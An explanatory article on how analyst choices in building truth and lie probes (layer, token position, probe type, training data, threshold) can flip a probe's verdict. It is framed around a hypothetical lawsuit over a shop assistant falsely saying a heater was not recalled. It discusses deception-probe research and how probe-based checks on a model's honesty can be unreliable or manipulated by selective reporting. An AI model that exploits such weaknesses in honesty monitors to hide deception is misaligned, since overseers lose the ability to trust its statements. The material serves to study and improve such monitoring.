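# Analytic flexibility in truth probing: how layer, token position, probe type, training data and threshold change the verdict

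## What a truth probe is and which choices the analyst makes

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model represents a statement as true or false. Researchers train the classifier on statements they already know to be true or false, and leave the language model unchanged. The technique came from image recognition. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio trained simple classifiers on the internals of image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to language models and the truth of sentences. Lie and deception probes are similar but are trained on other labels, such as whether a prompt had told the model to be honest.

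Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer, "This heater has not been recalled," when the manufacturer has recalled it. The customer sues, and each side hires an expert to determine whether the model represented its claim as false. The answer would suggest whether the claim was something closer to a lie or an ordinary mistake, but the wording is the same either way. Both experts have full access to the model, and each builds a truth probe to answer the question.

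### From text to activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The heater sentence would probably become seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the full stop.

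The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers one after another. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes each layer as two additions. An attention step gathers information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. A feed-forward step then processes that vector alone and adds its result. The vector at layer 20 is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers up to that point have added, and it is called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. If the shop's model has 80 layers, the seven tokens of the heater sentence produce 7 × 80 = 560 activations, and a probe usually takes one of them,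 or an average of a few.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "heater" cannot reflect the word "not" two words later. Only the final token's activation can draw on the whole sentence, which is why Poulis and colleagues and many others use it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models encode cause and effect, uses the last token of the prompt for the same reason.

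### From activations to a verdict

The analyst begins with labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They kept to claims simple enough that the model very likely had the relevant knowledge, such as the false statement "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The analyst then runs each statement through the model and saves the activation at the chosen layer and token. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark used the layer 15 activation at the full stop.

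A linear probe then turns an activation into one number:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, and the weight vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The dot product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The offset b is a single number that shifts every score equally. With a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 1, 2) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. By convention, a higher score means the activation is more like those of the true statements. Researchers often call w the truth direction because the score rises as activations move along it.

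Fitting the probe means finding a w and a b that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. Logistic regression does this by adjusting w and b to minimise the average penalty across the examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes for sabotage and deception, writes the penalty for each example as log(1 + e^(−y × score)), where y is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. A true statement that scores 1.5 adds a penalty of 0.20, while a false statement with the same score adds 1.70. Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the difference-of-means or "mass-mean" probe, needs no search, because w is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

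Papers write the formula slightly differently. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation μ from h and drop b, but w·(h − μ) equals w·h − w·μ, so the w·μ term acts as the offset. *Telling FIBS* also divides by a fixed scale. These differences are not disagreements, though they could look like them to an outsider comparing two experts' reports.

The analyst then needs a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. Logistic regression uses a function that converts any score to a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 1.5 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. The customary threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0, but the analyst can choose another. If the heater sentence scores −0.4, the same probe and activation give the verdict "represented as false" with a score threshold of 0 and "represented as true" with a threshold of −0.6.

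### AUROC and the reversed probe

Before applying a probe to the heater sentence, a careful analyst tests it on labelled statements that were not used to fit it. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

If a probe gives three true statements scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and −1.0, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. This calculation uses no threshold. Adding 10 to every score would leave AUROC at 0.83 but put all five statements, including the false ones, above a threshold of 0.

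A probe that scores statements at random has an AUROC of about 0.5. A probe with an AUROC near 0 ranks nearly every true statement below nearly every false one, so it separates the two groups very well but has the sign backwards. Multiplying its scores by −1 turns an AUROC of 0.05 into 0.95. In general, reversing the sign of a predictor turns its AUROC into one minus that value, a rule that *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* applies to tumours.

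Reversed probes occur in practice. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" inserted. AUROC on the negated statements fell to about 0 between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, although by layer 8 the same probes were almost perfect on statements without "not". The heater claim also contains "not". If the shop's model behaved like Llama and the pattern carried over from cities to heaters, an expert who trained a layer 8 probe on plain statements would tend to get "represented as true" for this false claim. The expert could still truthfully report near-perfect test results on ordinary sentences. Only testing the probe on negated statements with known labels would reveal the sign error.

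Number comparisons give a second example. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers that use only the wording of statements, not the model's activations. A wording classifier trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" had an accuracy of 0.00. The obvious explanation is that it learned a cue such as "a high number in first place means true", which holds for "larger" and fails for "smaller". Marks and Tegmark's probe, also trained on "larger" and tested on "smaller", was nearly as reversed on LLaMA-2-13B, with an accuracy of 0.07, but close to chance on the 70B version, at 0.55. A truth probe can therefore fail by reversing true and false or by giving no information about truth, and changing its sign fixes only the first problem.

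### The five choices

Each step of the pipeline required a decision. The table lists the usual options and how many of them an expert might reasonably consider in the heater case.

| Choice | Usual options | Number in the heater case |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Any layer of the model, fixed beforehand or picked by its results on validation data | 80 |
| Token position | Last word; closing full stop; average over the whole answer; average without the last five tokens; chat-template tokens (the markers that separate user from assistant) | 5 |
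| Probe type | Logistic regression; linear support vector machine; difference of means; small neural network | 4 |
| Training data | City locations; the same with negations; translations; number comparisons; statements joined by "and"; company facts; mixed general claims; instruction pairs | 8 |
| Threshold | Probability of 0.5; the most accurate value on validation data; the value that holds false alarms to a set rate | 3 |

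A linear support vector machine uses the same kind of score as logistic regression but places the boundary to leave the widest gap between the two groups. A small neural network, or MLP, replaces w·h with a more flexible function, so the boundary can curve. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares these same four probe types. An instruction pair consists of an honest prompt and a dishonest prompt, each placed before the same statement, and the probe learns to tell which prompt the model received. This is strictly a deception probe, but an expert could argue that it suits the heater question better than a classifier trained on city locations.

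Multiplying the options gives 80 × 5 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 38,400 specifications, each a complete procedure that ends in a verdict on the heater sentence. The figure is an illustration, and one could argue that it is too high or too low. Some combinations make no sense. For instance, a training set of bare statements about cities contains no chat-template tokens. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to running many analyses side by side, says analysts should judge whole combinations, because options that are sound separately may not fit together. It considers an analysis defensible if one could reasonably defend it in peer review as the only one applied.

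However, the table leaves out many choices. One is how strongly logistic regression penalizes large weights. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tries four values of this setting at every layer, and four values would bring the total to 153,600 if they applied to every probe type. Another is the wording of an instruction pair. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote 57 versions in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

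An expert could realistically work through thousands of these specifications. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes from different combinations of instruction pair, training set, token rule and layer. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a report on an online forum, covers about 1,500, from 8 fitting methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers. Probes take little compute to train, because one pass of the model over a training set yields the activations for every layer and token. Changing the threshold requires no training, so the 38,400 specifications need only 12,800 fitted probes.

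### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists call choices like these "researcher degrees of freedom". Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term in *False-Positive Psychology* for the many decisions in collecting and analysing data that have more than one acceptable answer and can alter the result. They looked at how roughly 30 articles in one journal had treated suspiciously fast reaction times. Some researchers discarded the fastest 2.5 per cent, while others discarded anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily incorrect, so a researcher who wants a particular result could choose a rule that favours it.

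To show what such flexibility can produce, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment on 20 students and reported, truthfully and with a conventional test, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger. In their simulations, combining four common kinds of flexibility raised the false-positive rate from a nominal 5 per cent to 61 per cent.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that even a single analysis can be a problem if the researcher chose it after seeing the data. The choice may have been made for good reasons, but different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis. In their notation, y is the data, φ is the set of analytic choices and T is the result. An analyst who fixes the choices beforehand reports T(y; φ), while one whose choices respond to the data reports T(y; φ(y)), even if she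 computes only one number. Fishing means computing many results and reporting the best, so the standard defence, "I only ran one analysis", answers a charge of fishing but doesn't show that the choices were independent of the data. According to *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, choices about preparing the data count as well. For a probe, these would include dropping awkward statements from the training set.

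### Accuracy, drift and cherry-picking

An expert can arrive at one of the 38,400 specifications in quite different ways, and it matters which.

She may choose for accuracy by comparing candidate probes on validation data and taking the one with the highest AUROC before she scores the heater sentence. The disputed sentence then doesn't influence the choice, and an expert for the other side who followed the same rule on the same data would choose the same probe. This is ordinary good practice, though the chosen probe's validation AUROC will tend to overstate how well it performs on new data.

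The shop's expert may also drift toward the verdict her client wants without intending to. Suppose she tries a sensible specification and gets "represented as false", which is bad for her client. She looks again, notices that the training set contained no negated sentences, adds some, and now gets "represented as true". The correction is a real improvement and she can defend it, but she probably wouldn't have looked again if the first verdict had been welcome. Simmons and colleagues attribute this behaviour to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a certain result, and explicitly not to malice. An expert paid by one side faces that ambiguity and wants the result that helps her client.

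Or she may cherry-pick by running several hundred specifications on the heater sentence, reporting only one that favours the client, and writing a justification for it afterwards. *Garden of forking paths*, a glossary entry from the open-research training network FORRT, distinguishes such deliberate practices from unintended ones and notes that the effect on the results can be the same.

In all three cases, the court may receive the same document, with one specification, one verdict and a respectable reason for every choice. But the remedy differs from case to case. Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers disclose their decisions. They assumed that the vast majority of researchers try to be honest, and conceded that disclosure rules would not help against deliberate deception.

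## How choosing among many probes biases the result

An expert who fits many probes and reports one usually reports an extreme result rather than a typical one. Basic probability theory shows how far the two can differ and why testing the chosen probe on new data only partly solves the problem.

### The chance of at least one wrong verdict

Suppose each probe gives the wrong verdict on 5 per cent of statements. A single probe is then right about the heater sentence with probability 0.95. If K probes make their errors independently, all of them are right with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself K times, so

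P(at least one wrong verdict) = 1 − 0.95^K

This gives a chance of 23 per cent for 5 probes, 64 per cent for 20 and 99 per cent for 100. An expert whose client needs the wrong verdict, and who tries 14 probes, has a better than even chance of finding one that gives it, even if every one of them is good. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe the same problem in searches over hyperparameters, the settings an analyst chooses before training, such as a probe's layer. They warn that false positives are "almost certain to emerge" when the search space is large enough.

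Real probes don't err independently. Two logistic regressions trained on the same cities at layers 20 and 21 will probably get many of the same statements wrong. If 20 probes are four groups of five identical copies, only four can err independently, and the chance of at least one error drops from 64 per cent to 1 − 0.95^4, or 19 per cent. If all 20 are identical, it is 5 per cent.

Classifiers in other areas tend to be right and wrong on the same items. If two classifiers with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ erred independently, they would be both right or both wrong on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of the items. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their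 errors were independent.

However, when some statements are harder than others, the probes' errors partly overlap, and the average over all statements can mislead in a dispute about one of them. Suppose every probe is right on 90 per cent of statements, and on the remaining 10 per cent each probe is right only half the time, independently of the others. Each probe still has an error rate of 5 per cent, and over all statements the chance that at least one of 20 probes errs is only about 10 per cent. But if the heater sentence is one of the hard statements, which nobody knows beforehand, that chance is practically 100 per cent, and either expert could get the verdict she wants within a few tries.

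### The best score among worthless probes

Selection also inflates the evidence that a probe works. Take a probe whose scores have nothing to do with truth. Its AUROC should be 0.5, but on a small test set it will land somewhat above or below by luck. With m true and n false statements and no tied scores, the standard error (the typical size of that luck) is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 25 true and 25 false statements, the standard error of a worthless probe's AUROC is √(51/7,500), or about 0.082. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.51 above. The best of 20 worthless probes therefore has an average AUROC of 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.082 = 0.65, and the best of 100 has an average of 0.71.

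| Number of probes (K) | Chance that at least one 95%-accurate probe errs | Average best AUROC among worthless probes | Average worst AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The last column is the gap between the highest AUROC, reported by an expert who wants to show that the model's activations separate true company statements from false ones, and the lowest, reported by an expert who wants to show that they don't. The gap widens as they try more probes, but the growth slows, and going from 100 probes to 1,000 adds only 0.12.

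The same arithmetic applies to the scores of the heater sentence. If the scores from all defensible specifications, put on a common scale, average one standard deviation above the threshold, about 84 per cent of specifications give "represented as true". But the lowest of 20 independent scores lies, on average, 0.87 standard deviations below the threshold, and the chance that at least one of the 20 gives "represented as false" is 97 per cent. The customer's expert can report that one specification even though most of the evidence supports the opposite verdict.

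Correlation between scores narrows the gap, because whatever the scores have in common shifts both experts' results equally. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the gap halves and the best of 20 worthless probes averages 0.58 instead of 0.65. A larger test set also narrows the gap. With 250 true and 250 false statements, the standard error is 0.026 and the best of 20 independent worthless probes averages 0.55.

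Selection biases the result very little when the test set is very large. Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could evaluate more than 257,000 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95 per cent chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true one. The calculation assumes that nobody chose the classifiers in response to earlier results on those images. An expert who writes fifty company facts to test probes for a lawsuit has a thousandth as much data, so selection can bias the result much more.

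### Circular analysis and fresh data

Neuroscientists met this problem when they began training classifiers on brain scans. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They demonstrated the problem with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or, in another task, whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between conditions. They then split the scans, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

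They then put random numbers through the same procedure and got equivalent results. This happened because they had used the test data to help choose the voxels, even though the split between training and test data looked clean. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to the chance level of 50 per cent. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant.

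Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent of them. The circular step may not have mattered to a paper's main claim, and the distortion may have been small, so they did not conclude that all these papers were wrong.

Choosing a layer or token position for a truth probe corresponds to choosing voxels. A researcher who trains each probe on half of her statements, tests it on the other half and reports the layer with the best test result has double-dipped, even though no statement appears in both halves. The remedy is to choose the probe on one set of statements and test it on another. A worthless probe that reached 0.65 through selection will average 0.50 on new statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* follows this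 rule by choosing among 32 layers using only its training data, through cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data, scoring the rest and rotating the parts. As Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out, an analyst who wants to report the cross-validated score must repeat the selection inside every rotation.

In practice, the inflation from choosing a layer ranges from trivial to serious. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed a fixed layer in each of three language models for truthfulness and two other concepts. The best layer, chosen on one split and measured on another, beat the fixed layer by at most 0.006 AUROC. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model for information about the characters in words and found an average inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task.

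The effect was larger in models of brain waves. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found that choosing the layer by its test result raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the best layer or the output layer scored higher. One of their benchmarks has only four people in its test set, so chance could strongly affect its results. The language-model results are closer to the heater case, and they suggest that inflated accuracy is a modest problem when neighbouring layers behave alike and test data are plentiful. But they cover only the choice of layer, and an expert can also vary the token position, probe type, training data and threshold.

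### Accurate probes that disagree

Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias from selection. They try to correct the first, distorted estimates, but do not address the second, selective reporting of accurate results. Selective reporting could affect the heater dispute even when both experts use fresh data.

Suppose both experts test their probes on new statements, and both probes are 95 per cent accurate. There are only two possible verdicts, so the probes disagree on a statement exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Each probe is wrong on 5 per cent of statements, so they can disagree on at most 10 per cent, which happens if they never err on the same statement. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5 per cent, and if their errors are identical, they never disagree.

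Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove the general version. Take the most accurate classifier of some kind, with error rate R, and any competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher. The share of items on which they conflict is at most

2R + ε

With R at 5 per cent and ε at 1 per cent, the limit is 11 per cent. Marx and colleagues show with a small example that classifiers can reach such a limit. Their 100 data points have two features, each 0 or 1, and a point is positive when exactly one feature is 1. A linear classifier can label at most 75 per cent of them correctly, and four different classifiers do so. Any two of the four disagree on 50 points, exactly twice their 25 per cent error rate, and on every point at least one of the four disagrees with the others.

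Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of items whose prediction depends on which good classifier the analyst picks. It can be much higher than the disagreement between any two classifiers. In principle, 20 probes could each be wrong about a different 5 per cent of statements. Every probe would be 95 per cent accurate and any two would disagree on only 10 per cent of statements, yet for every statement, one probe would give the wrong verdict.

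Real data fall between these extremes. Using records for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a classifier that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it about over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on the choice of classifier. The bound is looser for less accurate classifiers, so these percentages don't carry over to a probe with 95 per cent accuracy. But a defendant, like the shop's customer, gains nothing from high average accuracy if the classifiers disagree about her own case.

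Testing on fresh validation data can't reveal that an expert has exploited this. Suppose she has 20 probes that each score about 95 per cent on such data, and she picks the one whose verdict on the heater sentence suits her client. She can still truthfully report an accuracy of about 95 per cent, because the heater sentence was never in the validation data. The court can't check the verdict directly either, because even if the company's records show that the heater was recalled, they don't show what the model represented.

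Analysts can withhold a verdict when good classifiers conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends a measure called ambiguity from verdicts to probabilities. It counts an item as ambiguous if some competing model changes the item's estimated probability by at least a set amount. Ambiguity is the share of items that meet this condition, so it is also the share that analysts would leave undecided if they abstained on all of them.

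The 10 per cent limit also depends on the disputed statement resembling the validation statements. If two probes are each wrong on 5 per cent of statements about cities but 30 per cent of statements about product recalls, they can disagree on up to 60 per cent of the recall statements. Two probes could even agree on every plain statement about cities and disagree on every negated one, if one of them reverses its verdict when a statement contains "not", as the probes in Poulis and colleagues' experiment did.

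Choosing a probe on validation data can worsen results when those data differ from the target data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook wording and tested them on similar material in other styles. AUROC dropped by 0.095 on average when the researchers chose the best layer for each style, but by 0.160 when they chose the layer on textbook wording alone. Analysts may also reject the layer that validation selects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two published lie probes. The researchers considered these unusually early and used layers 22 and 36 for their main results. They reported both sets of results, but an expert for one side could make the same reasonable correction and report only the layer she preferred.

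### Questions with no unique answer

More data of the same kind may not settle which probe is right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many questions about the insides of neural networks have no unique answer in the data. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Correcting for the number of statistical tests removes that result, but Méloux and colleagues think the lack of unique answers is a deeper problem for interpretability.

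The concept they rely on is identifiability. A statistical model with an unknown quantity θ is identifiable if different values of θ always imply different distributions of the observable data:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

With enough data, an analyst can work out which parameter value is correct, provided that different values imply different data. To apply this to interpretability, Méloux and colleagues define a task by the questions about the network, the class of explanations allowed, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest expected error. For a truth probe, the questions are which label belongs to each activation, the class might be all linear classifiers, and the error is the classification loss.

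A toy example shows how a probe can fail this condition. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and for every statement about cities the two are equal: (1, 1) if the statement is true and (−1, −1) if it is false. A probe with weights of (2, 0) gives these statements scores of 2 and −2, and so do probes with weights of (0, 2) and (1, 1). Adding more city statements wouldn't distinguish the three probes. Now suppose the heater sentence has the activation (1, −1). The first probe gives it a score of 2, the second −2 and the third 0. Penalizing large weights would favour (1, 1), but only because of the penalty, since all three probes fit the training data equally well.

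Real activations leave far more room for this. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so with 500 training statements, infinitely many weight vectors give exactly the same 500 scores. Kriegeskorte and colleagues make the related point about brain scans that in 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate 100 data points perfectly, even if the two groups come from identical distributions.

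The verdict can be certain even when the probe's weights are not. In the toy example, all three probes give a statement with the activation (1, 1) a score of 2. Non-identifiability becomes a problem when features that went together in training no longer do so in a disputed statement, as may happen with negation. Méloux and colleagues call their framework tentative, and describe identifiability as only an analogy until researchers formalize interpretability as a statistical problem. They also hold that once analysts fix the questions, the class of explanations and the measure of error, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. In those terms, two experts who train on different kinds of statement are partly answering different questions.

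### Comparing a probe with a random network

In an interpretability version of the dead salmon experiment, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in those activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy on held-out sentences. This is likely because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can pick up on words like "terrible" even in an untrained model.

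Their appendix turns this into a test. The analyst fits the probe on the real network and records its accuracy, T. She then randomizes the network's weights, fits the same kind of probe again, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with accuracy of at least T) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If a single random network matches the real one, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

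Only some findings passed this test. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. For probes identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, and with much smaller effects than before. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The trained model's final layers did better than the random versions, even though those versions kept the original word vectors and only their later processing was randomized. In a similar comparison by Jeon and colleagues, untrained copies of half their brain-wave models classified sleep stages and emotions at least as well as the trained versions.

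Méloux and colleagues call passing this test "a very low bar", and passing would do little to settle the heater case. It can show that the probe detects something the model learned in training, but that something may not be truth. A trained network may encode the wording of a sentence better than a random one does, so a probe that relies on wording could pass. Both experts' probes could pass and still give opposite verdicts on the disputed statement, because the test only compares accuracy on labelled statements. The test also doesn't account for selection unless the analyst repeats her whole search on each random network. An expert who reports the best of 100 probes should compare it with the best of 100 on every random network.

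### When a search can support either conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, test the search for good training settings itself. An earlier study had compared methods for training an image classifier, tuning only the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and found that a popular method called Adam did worse than simpler ones. Cooper and colleagues reproduced that result, then also tuned a second setting of Adam's, and the difference nearly disappeared. Both analyses were reasonable and looked statistically convincing, yet they supported conflicting conclusions.

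To define the problem, they imagine a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can run any permitted search, choose its settings and erase results it doesn't like, but it has limited computing time t. A procedure is "t-non-deceptive" if the demon cannot reliably bring the researcher to either of two contradictory conclusions within that time. In their notation, where ◇_t means "the demon can bring it about within expected time t" and B means "the researcher concludes",

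¬(◇_t B p ∧ ◇_t B ¬p)

For the heater case, let p be "the model represents the sentence as true". The procedure fails the condition if one expert can reach p and the other can reach not-p with permitted specifications and a few days of computing. Cooper and colleagues hold that nobody can then claim to know p, even if the researcher who reached it acted in good faith. The demon is only the worst case, so a procedure that withstands it will also withstand accident and wishful thinking.

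As a defence, they propose a sceptical researcher who accepts p only if an ordinary analysis supports p and the demon could not have made one support not-p within the time limit. The demon cannot lead this researcher to both conclusions, because accepting not-p requires an ordinary analysis that supports not-p, and accepting p requires that the demon could not have produced one.

Checking everything a demon could do is usually impractical, so Cooper and colleagues also give a workable version for random search, in which the analyst draws settings at random. She splits the trials into R groups, analyses each separately and accepts a conclusion only if all R agree. The required R grows with the square root of the demon's time, so an honest researcher can guard against a demon that has much more time than she does.

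When they tried a looser version on the training methods, requiring a set level of agreement instead of unanimity, about 79 per cent of the resampled analyses led to the conclusion that the simplest method did not beat Adam. A researcher who required 75 per cent agreement would accept that conclusion, but requiring 80 per cent would leave them with no conclusion.

The guarantee protects against contradictory conclusions, but the accepted conclusion can still be false. If every probe in a set reverses on "not", the probes would agree on the wrong verdict. The guarantee also requires limits on how much the permitted searches can differ, and two opposed experts would have to agree on those limits before either scored the heater sentence.

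## Experiments on the choice of layer

Poulis and colleagues found the reversal on statements with "not" in Llama-3.1-8B, but it occurs only in some layers. Two experts who agree on everything except the layer could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the heater sentence.

### A probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues wanted to know whether a truth direction found at one layer, with one kind of statement, also works at other layers and for other kinds of statement. They used two Llama and two Gemma models, with 26 to 42 layers and up to about 9 billion parameters. They built nine tasks in which checking a statement takes more and more steps.

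| Task | What checking requires | Example of a statement |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
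| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece, followed by six cities |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. For every task and layer, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the last-token activations for 70 per cent of the statements and tested it on the rest. This produced 288 probes across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

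They first tested each probe on new statements from its own task. Probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and the harder counting tasks peaked much later. At layer 12, the A1 probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65. F3 was easy probably because a model can check two cities one by one without counting. A layer that suits claims about cities may therefore be a poor choice for a claim the model has to work out, such as whether a heater is still under warranty.

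They then tested the F0 probes on the other tasks. On plain city statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes ranked the negated statements of F1 in reverse, but by the middle layers they ranked them correctly. Testing only on plain statements would give almost the same score at layer 6 as at layer 20.

If the reversal occurred at the same relative depths in the shop's 80-layer model, it would affect roughly layers 10 to 25. This is a guess, because models larger than those Poulis and colleagues tested may behave differently.

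### Why the sign changes

The explanation draws on Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, who approximate the activation of a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whether or not the statement is negated. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

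A difference-of-means probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two. The true statements average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P, so the probe's weight vector points along t_G + t_P. Measured from the topic average, a negated statement then gets the score

(t_G + t_P)·(τ t_G − τ t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t| is the length of a vector. If t_G is longer, true negated statements score above false ones, as they should. If t_P is longer, the order reverses. If the two are equally long, every negated statement scores 0 and the probe gives no information.

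The heater claim is false and negated, so its score is |t_P|² − |t_G|². If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, the score is 3 and the verdict is "represented as true". Swapping the lengths changes the score to −3 and the verdict to "represented as false".

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at each layer, which corresponds roughly to the direction's squared length. In Llama-3.1-8B, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1 at layer 7. Each explained about 0.33 at layer 12, and in the middle layers t_G became dominant as t_P declined. The formula predicts reversed verdicts at layer 7, little information around layer 12 and correct verdicts later, which fits the test results. Their probes used logistic regression, which can weight the two directions differently, so the formula explains the pattern better than it predicts exact scores.

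Marks and Tegmark had already seen this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false city statements separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the early layers represent something like "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China". A statement that links two closely associated things tends to be true, and its negation false.

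If this holds for product recalls, the shop's expert might find that her layer 8 probe gives "This heater has not been recalled" a high score because the model associates the heater with a recall. She would report "represented as true", although the score would be evidence that the model had information about the recall.

However, a model may not treat every sentence as either plain or negated. Bürger and colleagues found that statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" separated along t_G but not along t_P in LLaMA3-8B. The experts would have to use recall statements with known answers to test whether "has not been recalled" behaves like "is not in Australia".

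### The dispute over two dimensions

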